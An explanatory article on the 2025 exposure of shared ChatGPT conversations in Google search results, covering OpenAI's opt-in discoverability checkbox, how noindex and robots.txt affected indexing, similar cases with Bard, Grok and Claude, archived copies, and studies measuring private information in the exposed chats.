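# Shared ChatGPT conversations in Google search results, July 2025

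## What happened in July and August 2025

In late July 2025, journalists found thousands of people's conversations with ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, in Google's search results. Each user had created a web link to a conversation and ticked a box that let search engines list it. Judging by the conversations' contents, many users had not meant to publish anything. *Google could be reading your ChatGPT conversations. Concerned?*, an article in the business magazine Fast Company, drew wide attention to the listings on 30 July. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was removing the box, which it called a "short-lived experiment", and began trying to get the pages out of the search engines.

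Only conversations that users had shared were exposed, and no hack was involved. Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google* ruled out both a hack and a leak, and *Private chats can be found on Google*, from the German technology site heise, attributed the problem to an option that users had misunderstood, not to a malfunction. Some headlines gave a different impression, such as VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes ChatGPT feature after private conversations leak to Google search*, but that article describes a feature that users had to switch on themselves, in several clicks.

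### Shared links

An ordinary ChatGPT conversation is private only in the sense that it sits in the user's account, where other members of the public cannot open it. OpenAI holds the text, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned earlier in July that a court could compel the company to produce it, according to Fast Company.

A shared link is a web address that ChatGPT creates for a copy of a conversation, which anyone with the address can read. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ* presents the links as a replacement for the "old and burdensome" method of sending screenshots. The copy includes every message up to the point of sharing, but leaves out later messages unless the user updates the link. By default, ChatGPT does not put the user's name on the page, but readers can see anything that users typed about themselves.

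The link has no expiry date, and a user with a personal account cannot restrict it to chosen readers. Strangers cannot open the page without the address, which is practically impossible to guess. *OpenAI Blocks ChatGPT Conversations From Indexing by Search Engines*, in CPO Magazine, compares the link to one for a Google document meant for a few collaborators and calls it "semi-private", which seems about right. A recipient can still pass the address on. If the user deletes the link, the page stops working, but a recipient who has already continued the conversation in their own account keeps that copy.

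People had ordinary reasons, unrelated to search engines, to want a link to a conversation. Fast Company suggested that a user might send the link to a close friend over WhatsApp or save it to come back to later.

Search engines crawl the web, fetching pages automatically, and then index pages by adding them to the catalogue they use to produce results. A web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, keeps dated copies of public web pages. Once a search engine has indexed a shared chat, the chat's hard-to-guess address no longer keeps it private, because a stranger can find the page by searching for words in it.

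### The sharing window

In *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) published a screenshot of the sharing window. Its heading was "Public link created". A sentence underneath repeated that ChatGPT had created a public link to the chat and added that the user could manage earlier shared chats in the settings. Below that was an unticked checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with the line "Allows it to be shown in web searches" beneath it. The window also contained the link, a black button for copying it, and icons for posting it to LinkedIn, Reddit and X.

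Engadget reported that the line about web searches, the more direct of the two explanations, was in a smaller, greyer font than the label.

The checkbox was therefore opt-in, meaning it stayed off until the user ticked it. If a user copied the link without ticking the box, friends could open the page, but OpenAI did not offer it to search engines. The link already existed when the user saw the box and worked without the tick, though heise suspected that some people thought the tick was necessary. The heading called the link "public" in either case, so the same word described a chat meant for one friend and a chat open to all of Google's users.

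### The help page in April

OpenAI seems to have introduced the discoverable option with little or no announcement. Goodwin, in *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears*, described a rollout with little promotion. Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025) reports that a search for the launch date found nothing.

The best clue is an edit to OpenAI's help page between 26 and 28 April 2025. *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*, in Windows Central, compared archived copies from those two dates. In the first, OpenAI answered no to whether users should expect shared links to show up in public search results. It wrote that the links were "intended for direct sharing between individuals" and that search engines did not index them. In the second, the answer still began with "No", but OpenAI now wrote that shared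 links stayed out of search results "by default" and that users could manually enable indexing when they shared a chat.

If the option arrived at about the time of that edit, it ran for a little over three months before OpenAI withdrew it on 31 July. That is longer than many readers would expect from the phrase "short-lived experiment", and long enough for people to make many links.

The two copies of the help page show that OpenAI was telling users about the option by 28 April, but they do not establish when it launched. Users may already have had it in mid-April, or may not have got it until May. A company can update a help page before or after it switches a feature on, and it can give the feature to a few users well before the rest. OpenAI's page was out of date at least once, when Windows Central found the text about enabling indexing still up after the option had been withdrawn.

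### 30 and 31 July

Fast Company ran a Google search for shared ChatGPT conversations and got nearly 4,500 results. The magazine thought this was probably not the full count, since Google may not index every such page. 404 Media later reported a far larger collection in *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. CPO Magazine, which dates the original report to 30 July, mistakenly credits Fast Company with a figure of over 100,000. Many of the 4,500 conversations contained nothing personal. In others, people wrote about matters such as addiction or abuse, and some gave enough detail about their lives that a reader might have identified them. Fast Company declined to link to any of the conversations.

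The article was a little confusing about how chats ended up on Google. It opened with Google indexing conversations that users had sent to friends, family or colleagues, and a reader who stopped there could easily have concluded that pressing "Share" was enough. Further down, it explained that shared links were not meant to appear in search by default and that users had to make them discoverable manually.

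The technology news site TechCrunch also covered the story on Thursday 31 July, by which time X users were arguing about it. OpenAI backed down the same day. VentureBeat reported that the decision came "within hours" of widespread criticism on social media. Other accounts say it took about a day, which is consistent because they count from the Fast Company report.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, announced the change in a post on X that Goodwin reproduced in full. He wrote that OpenAI had just removed a feature that let users make their conversations discoverable by search engines such as Google. The feature was meant "to help people discover useful conversations". Stuckey stressed that it was opt-in and that users had to pick a chat to share, then click a checkbox to share it with search engines too. He said OpenAI removed it because it "introduced too many opportunities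 for folks to accidentally share things they didn't intend ...". He added that OpenAI was also working to remove the indexed content from the relevant search engines, and that the change would reach all users by the following morning. He closed by calling security and privacy "paramount".

In his post, Stuckey mentioned accidental sharing, which implies that some people who ticked the box had not wanted their chats to appear in search results. The post did not include the number of affected chats or the date the experiment began, so outsiders had to work out both for themselves.

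### OpenAI's other statements

OpenAI told several outlets that week that the option was opt-in, but its statements were not quite consistent on whether anything had gone wrong.

OpenAI and Google at first gave Fast Company no comment. OpenAI later told the magazine in a statement, relayed by Macao News in *Your ChatGPT conversation could have ended up in Google search*, that conversations are private unless users choose to share them, and that shared ones appear in Google only if users explicitly select the box. The company also defended the box's labelling as "sufficiently clear". Engadget attributes that phrase to Stuckey personally, while *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) attributes it to OpenAI as its initial position. The phrase is hard to reconcile with the post on X, because a sufficiently clear label should not have left so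 many opportunities for accidents.

A spokesperson told BBC News that the option was a test of easier ways to share "helpful conversations", with users still in control. The BBC repeated the remark some weeks later in *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results*, a report about a rival chatbot. The spokesperson added that chats were private by default and that users had to opt in explicitly to share them. These remarks do not mention accidental sharing, which Stuckey gave as the reason for stopping.

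The computer magazine PCMag also reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed the option was an "experiment" that had now ended. The comment appears in an update reprinted in APH Networks' *After Backlash, ChatGPT Removes Option to Have Private Chats Indexed by Google*. PCMag added it after the checkbox had gone, and the same update describes the removal as still "rolling out to all users", so the comment is not evidence that the experiment had ended before 30 July. Stuckey's phrase "just removed" suggests that it had not.

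### The first days of August

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the change took effect on Friday 1 August, which fits the timetable in Stuckey's post. The newspaper overstated the change when it wrote that the option to share a chat was gone. OpenAI kept shared links and removed only the checkbox that offered to include them in web searches, so users could still send conversations to one another.

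Removing the pages that search engines had already indexed from their results took longer. This process, called de-indexing, takes a page out of a search engine's catalogue but leaves the page itself and any copies in place. PCMag's update already found no shared chats on Google, though Bing and DuckDuckGo were still returning some. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI warned that some conversations might stay visible for a time because search engines keep stored copies of pages. On 4 August, Constantinescu (2025), writing for the security company Bitdefender in *OpenAI Pulls ‘Make Chat Discoverable’ Feature from ChatGPT to Safeguard Privacy*, found Google largely cleared but named Brave, Bing and DuckDuckGo among the engines that still produced results.

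OpenAI has since rewritten the help page again. In December 2026, *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* states that shared pages are "not intended for search-engine indexing", which is close to the wording of 26 April 2025. OpenAI now also warns that this does not make a link private, since anyone who can open it can forward it.

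## How a shared chat became a search result

OpenAI's statements and Google's guides for website owners explain most of how a shared chat got from ChatGPT into Google's results. The main gap is how Google found the chats' addresses, which neither company explained in its statements that summer.

### From the checkbox to the search results

OpenAI gives shared chats web addresses that all begin the same way and end in an identifier for the conversation. The pages had no password, so a crawler that had the address could fetch a chat as easily as a friend could.

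OpenAI's help page explained what the box did, but not how it worked. Websites usually keep a page out of search results with noindex, an instruction to search engines not to list it. Pages shared with the box unticked probably carried noindex, and those shared with it ticked probably did not. The evidence for this is thin. Growtika's *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed, Then Removed From Search, But Still Remain Online* (2025), a marketing agency's blog post, reports that OpenAI added noindex tags to shared pages after the outcry, which suggests that the indexed pages had lacked them.

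Once Google had the address of a page without noindex, it could crawl and index the page as usual. The addresses all begin the same way, so people could limit a search to them and find many shared chats at once without guessing what anyone had written.

### How Google learned the addresses

There is no central registry of web pages, so Google has to keep looking for new ones. It finds many by following links from pages it has already visited. Website owners can also submit a list of their pages, called a sitemap.

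Google probably found some of the shared ChatGPT conversations through links that people had posted publicly. The sharing window had buttons for posting to social media, and crawlers can easily follow a link on a public forum. *Your ChatGPT conversations may be visible in Google Search* (2025) quotes the data scientist Christopher Penn, whose explanation also began with someone putting the link somewhere. But a user who sent a link over WhatsApp, or saved it for later, had not put it on a public page.

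A list supplied by OpenAI would cover those chats too. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search* quotes the company's statement that users opted in by "clicking a checkbox for it to be shared with search engines". That could mean that OpenAI sent the addresses to search engines, or only that it allowed them to list pages they found. The first reading fits the feature's purpose better, because an option meant to help people discover useful conversations would have worked poorly if users also had to post each link themselves. But this is an inference from what would have been sensible for OpenAI to do, and it does not show that a sitemap existed.

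The number of chats also does not show whether people had posted links to most of them. 404 Media reported nearly 100,000 conversations, and a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users could have posted links to that many.

Addresses can also leak through the advertising and analytics software that companies build into their websites. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed the same sensitive question into 20 chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Fifteen of the chatbots passed conversation addresses or identifiers to outside companies. The researchers tested ordinary chats, not shared pages, and did not trace whether any address ended up in a search index. This route is possible, but there is no evidence that Google found ChatGPT's shared links that way.

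In autumn 2025, a separate leak exposed ChatGPT prompts that users had not shared. According to Slashdot's *Did ChatGPT Conversations Leak... Into Google Search Console Results?*, the prompts appeared in Google Search Console, a tool that shows website owners which searches led to their pages.

### Noindex and robots.txt

A website can put a noindex instruction either in a tag in a page's code or in a header the server sends with the page. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, the two have the same effect. When Google's crawler, Googlebot, reads the instruction, Google drops the page from its results, even if other sites link to it. Not every search engine supports noindex, and those that do may interpret it differently.

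Robots.txt is a file that lists the addresses a website's owner doesn't want crawlers to fetch. Its main use is to stop crawlers from overloading the site, and Google's *Introduction to robots.txt* warns that it is "not a mechanism for keeping a web page out of Google". If another site links to a blocked page, Google can still list the page's address, without a description but possibly with the text of the link. Compliance is also voluntary, so a crawler can ignore the file and fetch the page.

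Noindex works only if the website allows Googlebot to crawl the page. Googlebot has to request the page to read its noindex tag or header, so if robots.txt also blocks the page, Google never finds the noindex and may still list the address.

### One invented chat, four outcomes

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help her write a complaint to her landlord about damp, then sends her brother a link to the chat. He posts it on a public tenants' forum with the words "my sister's letter about the damp".

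If the page has a noindex instruction and robots.txt allows crawling, Googlebot follows the link, fetches the page and reads the instruction. Google then leaves the chat out of its results, though people on the forum can still open it.

If the page carries noindex but robots.txt blocks crawling, Googlebot finds the link on the forum but does not fetch the page. Google may list the address, perhaps with the brother's words about the damp. It cannot index the letter itself, so a search for the landlord's name would not match the chat's text. Anyone who clicks on the result can still read the whole conversation.

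If a page has no noindex rule and isn't blocked, Google can fetch it and index all of its text. The landlord might then find the letter by searching for his own name. This was probably the case for ChatGPT chats whose users had ticked the box.

Finally, suppose the brother never posts the link. If nobody else posts it, the company submits no list, and the address does not become public some other way, Google cannot find the page, so the chat stays out of the results whatever its settings. But the woman is relying on everyone who has the link to keep it private. If the page has neither noindex nor a block, one forum post a year later could be enough to get the whole chat indexed.

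### Bard and Grok

ChatGPT users could leave a box unticked if they didn't want a shared chat to appear in search results. Search engines have also indexed shared chats from three other chatbots, none of which offered a separate choice about search.

The first case involved Google's own chatbot, then called Bard. About a week after Google added shared conversations to Bard, Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reported that Google Search was indexing them. Robots.txt did not block the pages, and the number of listed addresses doubled overnight. Google also used some of the chats as featured snippets, the highlighted answers at the top of its results. A Google representative said on 26 September that the company had not intended any of this.

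The Bard team then blocked the pages with robots.txt, the method Google advises against for keeping pages out of search results. An outside search specialist pointed out that the addresses could still be listed and said the team should also use Google's removal tool. The results were gone by 28 September. Jack Krawczyk of the Bard team said Google had indexed only the shared chats that blogs, forums or other public pages linked to. Posted links are probably the whole explanation for Bard, since Google could see both the Bard pages and its own index.

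Search engines indexed far more shared chats from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports more than 370,000. Pressing "Share" created an address for the chat, with no warning that the conversation could become public. Nolan writes that these links were "automatically published on Grok's website" and left open to search engines. If that means the site linked to the chats, a crawler could have found them without any user posting a link. But it may only mean that the pages were live, in which case it is as unclear how crawlers found them as it is for ChatGPT.

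### Claude

Shared chats from Anthropic's chatbot Claude turned up in search results in 2025 and again in July 2026. Anthropic had taken more precautions than xAI, but they did not work as intended.

In 2025, hundreds of Claude conversations were searchable. Anthropic said users had posted the links online, according to MediaPost's *Google Responds To Reports That AI Chats Leak Into Search*. The company said it gave search engines no directories or sitemaps of shared chats and blocked their crawlers. But Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’* cites a Forbes interview with an identifiable user who denied posting the conversation. This is only mild evidence against Anthropic's account, since someone else who received the link could have posted it.

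On the weekend of 25 and 26 July 2026, Reddit users found shared Claude chats on Google again. Anthropic repeated its explanation, telling Android Authority that the links were "not guessable or discoverable unless people choose to share them themselves" (*Ever shared a Claude chat?*, 2026). Google also suggested that people might have posted the addresses on social media or forums.

Outside checks found a problem that this explanation does not address. Since at least September 2025, Anthropic's robots.txt file had included an instruction for crawlers not to fetch shared chats, according to an archived copy that WIRED found. Google could still list an address that it found elsewhere, as with the invented chat about the damp.

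Two checks for a noindex instruction gave different results. WIRED found no noindex tag in a sample of the exposed pages. Matt Southern tested a live page on 27 July for Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* and found an equivalent instruction in the header. Both findings could be right, because a page can carry the instruction in its header without having a tag in its code. Anthropic could also have added the header after Google listed the pages, and Southern could not tell when it first appeared. Neither a tag nor a header would have worked while robots.txt blocked Googlebot from the pages.

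Anthropic's account is compatible with the technical findings. Users may well have posted the links, but Anthropic's settings still left Google free to list them. A noindex rule that Google could read would have kept the chats out of search results even if the links were posted on a forum.

The chats were mostly gone from Google by Monday 27 July, although Bing still showed about 612 results when WIRED checked. Artifacts, the documents and small apps that people make with Claude, stayed on Google longer. Southern found that robots.txt did not cover their public addresses. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* reports that they were still there that Monday, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Think before you link* (2026) found some on 19 August.

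On its help page *Public links for shared chats*, Anthropic now answers the question of whether search engines can index shared chats with "We ask them not to." It says that every shared page carries noindex and that a privately sent link "won't land in search results on its own", and it clearly warns users to "treat a public link as public". The page does not mention robots.txt. If the old robots.txt block is still in place, Google cannot read the noindex.

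### Google's statement on responsibility

Google held OpenAI responsible for the ChatGPT listings. A Google spokesperson told Ars Technica (*ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*, 2025) that no search engine controls which pages are public, and that publishers have "full control over whether they are indexed".

OpenAI created the pages for shared chats, put them on the open web and designed the checkbox that let search engines index them. It could have kept the chats out of search results by leaving noindex on every page.

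"Full control" is too strong, however. A publisher can keep a page out of Google if it uses the noindex instruction and lets Googlebot read it. If the publisher blocks the crawler instead, which is a natural mistake, Google may still list the page's address. Google made much the same mistake with Bard, even though it wrote the instructions. Publishers also cannot control search engines that ignore noindex.

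"Publisher" here means OpenAI, not the user who wrote the chat. OpenAI could change the settings of every shared page at once. The user could leave the box unticked or delete the link, but could not edit the page's code or OpenAI's robots.txt file.

By July 2026 Google's wording was more careful. It told Android Authority that it gives site owners "clear controls" over crawling and indexing and always respects their directives. That is consistent with what happened to Claude, because Google could list the addresses even if Googlebot obeyed the robots.txt block. Google was following its published rules, but few website owners would expect them to have this result.

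### Getting the pages out again

The slow way to remove a page from Google's results is to add noindex or delete it, then wait for Googlebot to visit again. Google warns that the return visit may take months if the page is not important, and a shared chat is unlikely to qualify as important.

The quick way to remove pages from Google's results is a request from the website's owner. According to Google's *Removals and SafeSearch reports tool*, requests usually take up to a day to process, and Google may not accept them. A single request can cover every address that begins the same way, so OpenAI would not have needed to list the shared chats one by one. The block lasts about six months and affects only Google. Google tells owners who want a permanent removal to delete the page or its content, put it behind a password, or add noindex.

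OpenAI seems to have used both noindex and a removal request. Growtika reports that it did, and that Google complied. Neither company named the removal tool, but the timing fits a removal request because the chats had gone from Google by the time of PCMag's update, far sooner than ordinary recrawling would probably have cleared thousands of pages. Other search engines took longer, as expected if OpenAI sent the removal request only to Google.

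OpenAI was probably right to leave the shared pages open to crawlers in robots.txt, although Growtika criticised it for doing so. Googlebot had to fetch the pages to read the new noindex tags, and a block could have left the addresses eligible to reappear in search results when a temporary removal expired.

None of this took the pages offline. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) found that many of the exposed links still worked after the Claude results vanished in 2026. Search Engine Journal warned in 2025 that deleting a ChatGPT conversation from the chat history did not delete its shared link. OpenAI now says that deleting the conversation also deletes the link. Once a page is gone, anyone can ask Google to remove the outdated result, but Google does not control copies in web archives.

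## How many chats were exposed and what they revealed

The public figures for how many chats were exposed come from outsiders who counted the chats they could find. Fast Company's search had returned about 4,500. In August 2025, 404 Media and others reported totals more than twenty times as large. One came from Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), a newsletter article by the investigator Henk van Ess, who worked with the Belgian researcher Nicolas Deleur. Two more totals covered several chatbots and came from 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats* and a researcher's blog post on julian-b.xyz, *I scraped every public LLM chat so you didn't have to* (2025).

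| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100,000 | 404 Media, 5 August | Shared ChatGPT chats that Google had indexed |
| 110,000 | Digital Digging | ChatGPT chats in the Wayback Machine |
| More than 130,000 | 404 Media, second article | Chats from several chatbots on the Internet Archive |
| 143,142 | julian-b.xyz | Shared links from six chatbots, found through the Internet Archive |

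Only the first figure is about Google. It comes from a researcher who scraped the chats and gave 404 Media access to them. 404 Media reported that OpenAI did not dispute the total when asked, which is weaker than confirming it, though OpenAI had good reason to correct an exaggerated number. Since one person may have shared several chats, the number of people who shared them may be lower.

Digital Digging reported that OpenAI had removed nearly 50,000 chats from Google but did not explain how it got that number, which is about half of 404 Media's total. The figure may be lower because OpenAI was still removing pages at the time, or because some of the scraped chats had already dropped out of the index. Google had probably listed tens of thousands of chats, perhaps as many as 100,000.

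The two largest figures include chats from Claude, Grok and other chatbots, so they are not estimates of how many ChatGPT users were affected. Both may describe the same collection at different stages. Adding any of the four figures together would count some chats twice, since Google and the Internet Archive could both have had the same page.

### Archived chats and the checkbox

An archived chat does not prove that its user ticked the box to make it discoverable. Some copies are older than that option, which OpenAI's help page first mentioned in late April 2025. According to an editor's note in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1186* (2025), the Internet Archive had saved many of the chats by June 2024. In *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine*, Hakan, a cybersecurity reporter who later downloaded some of the copies, gives an example saved on 28 March 2025.

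The archive could save a shared chat even if the user had not ticked the checkbox, because noindex does not stop anyone from opening or copying a page. It also held shared chats from other companies' chatbots, which had no such checkbox. According to julian-b.xyz, Google had never indexed the chats from several of those companies.

Digital Digging exaggerated when it wrote that clicking "Share" created a permanent record, because the archive could not copy a conversation without its address. *SHARECHAT*, a study of shared conversations (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), found that people often post such links on X, Reddit and Discord, which may explain many of the copies. But nobody has shown how all the addresses reached the archive.

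Some of the archived chats surely belonged to people who had ticked the box. No published count separates them from the rest, so the number of users who opted in cannot be worked out from the 110,000 figure.

### The copies that OpenAI left behind

After OpenAI removed the shared chats from Google's search results, copies remained in the Wayback Machine. Its director, Mark Graham, told Digital Digging that the Wayback Machine had received no large-scale request to exclude ChatGPT's shared links. He added that if OpenAI asked, "we would probably honor that request". Digital Digging contacted OpenAI but got no reply.

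The clean-up was incomplete because deleting a shared link removed the page from ChatGPT's website but could leave a complete copy of the conversation public elsewhere. OpenAI was much better placed than its users to fix this, since it could have asked for all the copies to be excluded at once.

The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) reported on 11 August that more than 100,000 chats were still accessible "through internet searches". That wording does not distinguish between a search engine and an archive. According to Digital Digging, the chats were no longer visible to Google, but anyone with the address of an archived copy could still open it.

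Public access to the copies had ended by 12 December 2025 at the latest, more than four months after OpenAI withdrew the checkbox. Hakan downloaded more than 10,000 pages over about three days, but the server refused access when Hakan tried to fetch the rest a few days later. The reporter concluded that all the chats had been removed. The newsletter issue describing this is undated, but it mentions a Washington Post analysis from November 2025, and the next issue came out on 12 December.

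Hakan does not report who asked for the change. OpenAI may have finally requested it, or the archive may have acted on its own. The error shows only that the public could not open the copies, so the archive may have kept them.

The archived pages also contained IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet. Hakan (2025), in *The Curious Case of ChatGPT-share*, describes a test in which a colleague opened a shared chat twice over different connections. The address in the page changed each time, so it belonged to whoever was viewing the chat. The addresses in the archived copies therefore seem to be the archive's own, not those of ChatGPT users.

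### What reporters found in the chats

Most of the chats were harmless, according to Digital Digging. 404 Media's collection included many requests for LinkedIn posts, as well as what appeared to be non-disclosure agreements, discussions of confidential contracts and questions about relationships. An AI strategy adviser told The Irish Times that some chats contained legal strategies, health conditions or political dissent in authoritarian countries. Dissent is a particular concern because a user's own government could read the chats.

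Other chats exposed login details for software. The julian-b.xyz post reports identifiers for Amazon Web Services accounts and an access token for another online service. A token can work like a password, but an Amazon access key ID only works with a secret key. The post also says that the Claude chats showed their creators' full names, which ChatGPT's shared pages left out by default.

Reporters could not always tell whether a chat was sincere. Futurism's *Damning Details* pointed out that the user in one of Digital Digging's most striking examples might have been testing the chatbot's safeguards. Van Ess had withheld the link, so Futurism could not read the conversation, though Digital Digging said it had verified the details as far as it could. Examples like this show what a shared chat can contain, but not how common such chats were, because they were chosen for being striking.

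De Vynck and Merrill used a list from van Ess to download 93,268 archived chats, dating from June 2024 to August 2025, for the Washington Post article *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for*. They analysed the roughly 47,000 that were mainly in English. About 10% appeared to show people talking to ChatGPT about emotions. Users had typed in more than 550 different email addresses and 76 phone numbers, some of which were already public.

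That is about one email address for every 85 chats. Some of the most sensitive conversations were about people other than the user. For example, users asking for help with a letter or lawsuit about a family dispute often described relatives in detail. Those relatives had no say in whether the chat was shared and may never have used ChatGPT.

The Post's sample does not represent ordinary ChatGPT use. It contained a larger share of abstract discussions, factual questions and practical tasks than OpenAI found in its own study of users' messages. The Post acknowledges this, and adds that many users may not have realised their chats would be preserved.

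### Reuse in research

Yan and colleagues built the ShareChat dataset from shared links they found with the Wayback Machine. It contains 142,808 conversations, including 102,740 from ChatGPT, which date from May 2023 to August 2025. The total is close to julian-b.xyz's 143,142 only by coincidence. ShareChat includes Perplexity and Gemini, which the blog post does not cover, and leaves out Copilot, Mistral and Qwen.

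Yan and colleagues published the dataset after using software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses and other personal details. They checked the results with a language model and by hand. The licence allows only non-commercial research and forbids attempts to identify people.

The archive's decision to block access did not affect the ShareChat collection. *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, a later study of how people question chatbots' answers, used a release downloaded on 1 August 2026 that contained 94,086 ChatGPT conversations. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) also draws on ShareChat but does not republish the raw conversations. Removing personal details makes this reuse much less risky than leaving the original pages online, but users who deleted their links have no obvious way to know that their words are in a dataset.

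### The *Chatbot Confessions* study

*Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, published in the 2026 Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies, provides the most detailed evidence on how much private information the chats contained. In August 2025 the researchers used web archives and search engines to collect shared chats from ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and they analysed 100,342 of them. As with the other archive collections, there is no way to tell which ChatGPT users had ticked the box to make their chats discoverable.

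The researchers kept only what users had typed and discarded the chatbots' replies. They then searched the text for private information in two stages. First, software looked for information with a predictable format, such as email addresses, phone numbers and social security numbers, and replaced each item with a coded placeholder. Second, a language model running on the researchers' own computer looked for disclosures that depend on context, such as a mention of an illness or an employer, and sorted them using a list of 44 kinds of private data. The model was supposed to ignore public information, such as a politician's name.

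The model found at least one privacy issue in 8,131 chats, or 8.1%. The rate varied greatly between chatbots:

| Chatbot | Chats analysed | Chats with a privacy issue | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 87,035 | 6,135 | 7.0% |
| Gemini | 10,736 | 1,051 | 9.8% |
| Copilot | 2,571 | 945 | 36.8% |

For the ChatGPT incident, 7% is the more relevant figure. Copilot provided fewer than 3% of the chats but nearly 12% of those with an issue. The reason is unclear. Copilot users may share different kinds of conversations, or the method may work differently on their chats.

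The 8,131 chats contained 9,623 separate issues. Of the 8,846 that fell into a single category, 39% concerned location and 25% concerned profile details such as names, jobs and family. Identification numbers and account names made up 12%, and contact details 9%. Financial details accounted for 5%, health for 4%, and passwords and other login credentials for 3%.

The model also rated each issue's severity, based on how sensitive the information was, how easily it could identify someone and whether the user had revealed an actual value. It rated 76.1% of the issues as low-risk, 20.6% as high-risk and 2.6% as critical, with hardly any in between. Even if each high-risk or critical issue had been in a different chat, only about 2.2% of the chats would have had one.

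The low-risk majority is hard to interpret. Under the study's rules, an issue that reveals an actual value, such as a real email address, should be rated at least high-risk, so a low-risk issue should only mention private information without revealing it. If the model followed these rules, about three quarters of the issues revealed no private values. But it may not have followed them strictly. Mollaeefar and colleagues write that the low-risk group includes references to public figures, which the model was supposed to ignore.

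A high-risk rating does not always mean that a chat revealed sensitive information. For example, the paper's rules give that rating to a question about the format of social security numbers, even if the user doesn't reveal one. A critical rating requires an actual value. Only 247 issues met that standard, and they included health records, login credentials and information about children.

### Long chats and late disclosures

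Mollaeefar and colleagues found that 60% of disclosures in longer conversations came in the last quarter of the chat. They suggest that users may become less careful about privacy as a conversation goes on.

This result comes from only 407 chats, about 5% of those with a privacy issue. The researchers had to split these chats up for the language model, generally because the user had typed or pasted more than 20,000 characters. The median chat in the study had 335 characters of user text, so the 60% figure doesn't show when people disclose things in a conversation of ordinary length.

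The study's measure of position may also have exaggerated the pattern. The researchers divided the number of the message containing the disclosure by the total number of messages the user had sent. In a chat with three long messages, the possible positions are 33%, 67% and 100%, so no disclosure can fall in the first quarter, and any disclosure in the final message counts as being in the last quarter. How much this matters depends on how many messages the 407 chats contained.

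Even if the pattern is real, it may have a less worrying explanation than carelessness. Mollaeefar and colleagues acknowledge that users may give background first and specific details later because the task requires it. Someone drafting a formal letter, for instance, might settle the wording before adding names and addresses.

The study also found issues in 20% of these very long chats, 2.5 times the overall rate. A longer chat gives people more chances to reveal something, but it also gives the model more chances to raise a false alarm, and one false alarm was enough to count the whole chat.

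### Checking the 8% figure

To test the method, three privacy experts read 200 of the chats and the researchers compared their majority verdict with the model's:

| | Experts found an issue | Experts found no issue |
|---|---|---|
| Model found an issue | 69 | 14 |
| Model found no issue | 31 | 86 |

The experts agreed with 83% of the model's flags (a precision of 0.83), and the model flagged 69% of the chats in which the experts found an issue (a recall of 0.69). It therefore missed disclosures more often than it flagged them wrongly.

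The test sample had a different mix of chats from the full collection, so its results can't be used to correct the 8% figure by simple scaling. The experts found issues in 100 of the 200 test chats and the model in 83, which would raise the figure to 9.8% if the mixes were the same. But the researchers stratified the sample, deliberately drawing from chats with and without privacy issues. Half of the sample had an issue according to the experts, whereas the model flagged only 8% of the full collection.

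Other corrections give very different answers. The model wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 chats that the experts considered clean. If it had made both kinds of error at the same rates throughout the collection, it would have flagged at least 14% of all chats, even if none contained anything private. It flagged 8%, so those rates cannot hold for the whole collection.

The experts found issues in 31 of the 117 chats that the model passed as clean. If the same proportion held for all the chats it passed, about 31% of chats overall would have issues. That estimate would be reasonable if the researchers picked the 117 chats at random from all those the model passed, but the paper does not describe the sampling in enough detail to tell. The 8% is best understood as the share of chats that this method flagged. The experts' review suggests that the true share is higher, but it is not enough to establish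 how much higher.

The breakdown by type needs similar caution. In the 200 test chats, the model flagged location data 24 times, while the experts averaged about 12. It often flagged a city name that the experts did not think could identify anyone. It flagged profile details only 40 times, against the experts' average of 68, partly because it missed clues about people's jobs. Location may therefore not be the most common type of disclosure, though it ranked first in the study. The counts for health were much closer, with 21 from the model and an average of about 22 from the experts.

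### Whether 8% is a lower bound

Mollaeefar and colleagues argue that private chats probably contain more disclosures than shared ones, because users had considered the shared chats suitable for others to read. That would make 8% a lower bound. The argument is plausible, since people presumably avoid sharing many of their most sensitive conversations.

But the argument assumes that users knew who might read the chats. The researchers write elsewhere in the paper that the public backlash suggests many did not know. Someone who thought they were sending a link to one close friend had little reason to choose an impersonal conversation.

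Sharing could also favour chats with more personal information. People are more likely to send someone a draft of a CV or a difficult letter than a question about how to boil an egg, and private accounts presumably contain many such quick questions. The study examined no unshared chats, so it cannot show which effect is larger.

The researchers have a better case that 8% is too low for the shared chats themselves. The model's input did not include uploaded files or the chatbots' replies, and the experts found uploaded CVs and prescriptions, and replies that revealed private information. The study also had no categories for religion, race, political opinion or sexual orientation, because such disclosures are often implicit and hard to judge consistently. A chat that exposed someone's opposition to their government could therefore have counted as having no privacy issue.

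## Why ticking the box was weak consent, and what would work better

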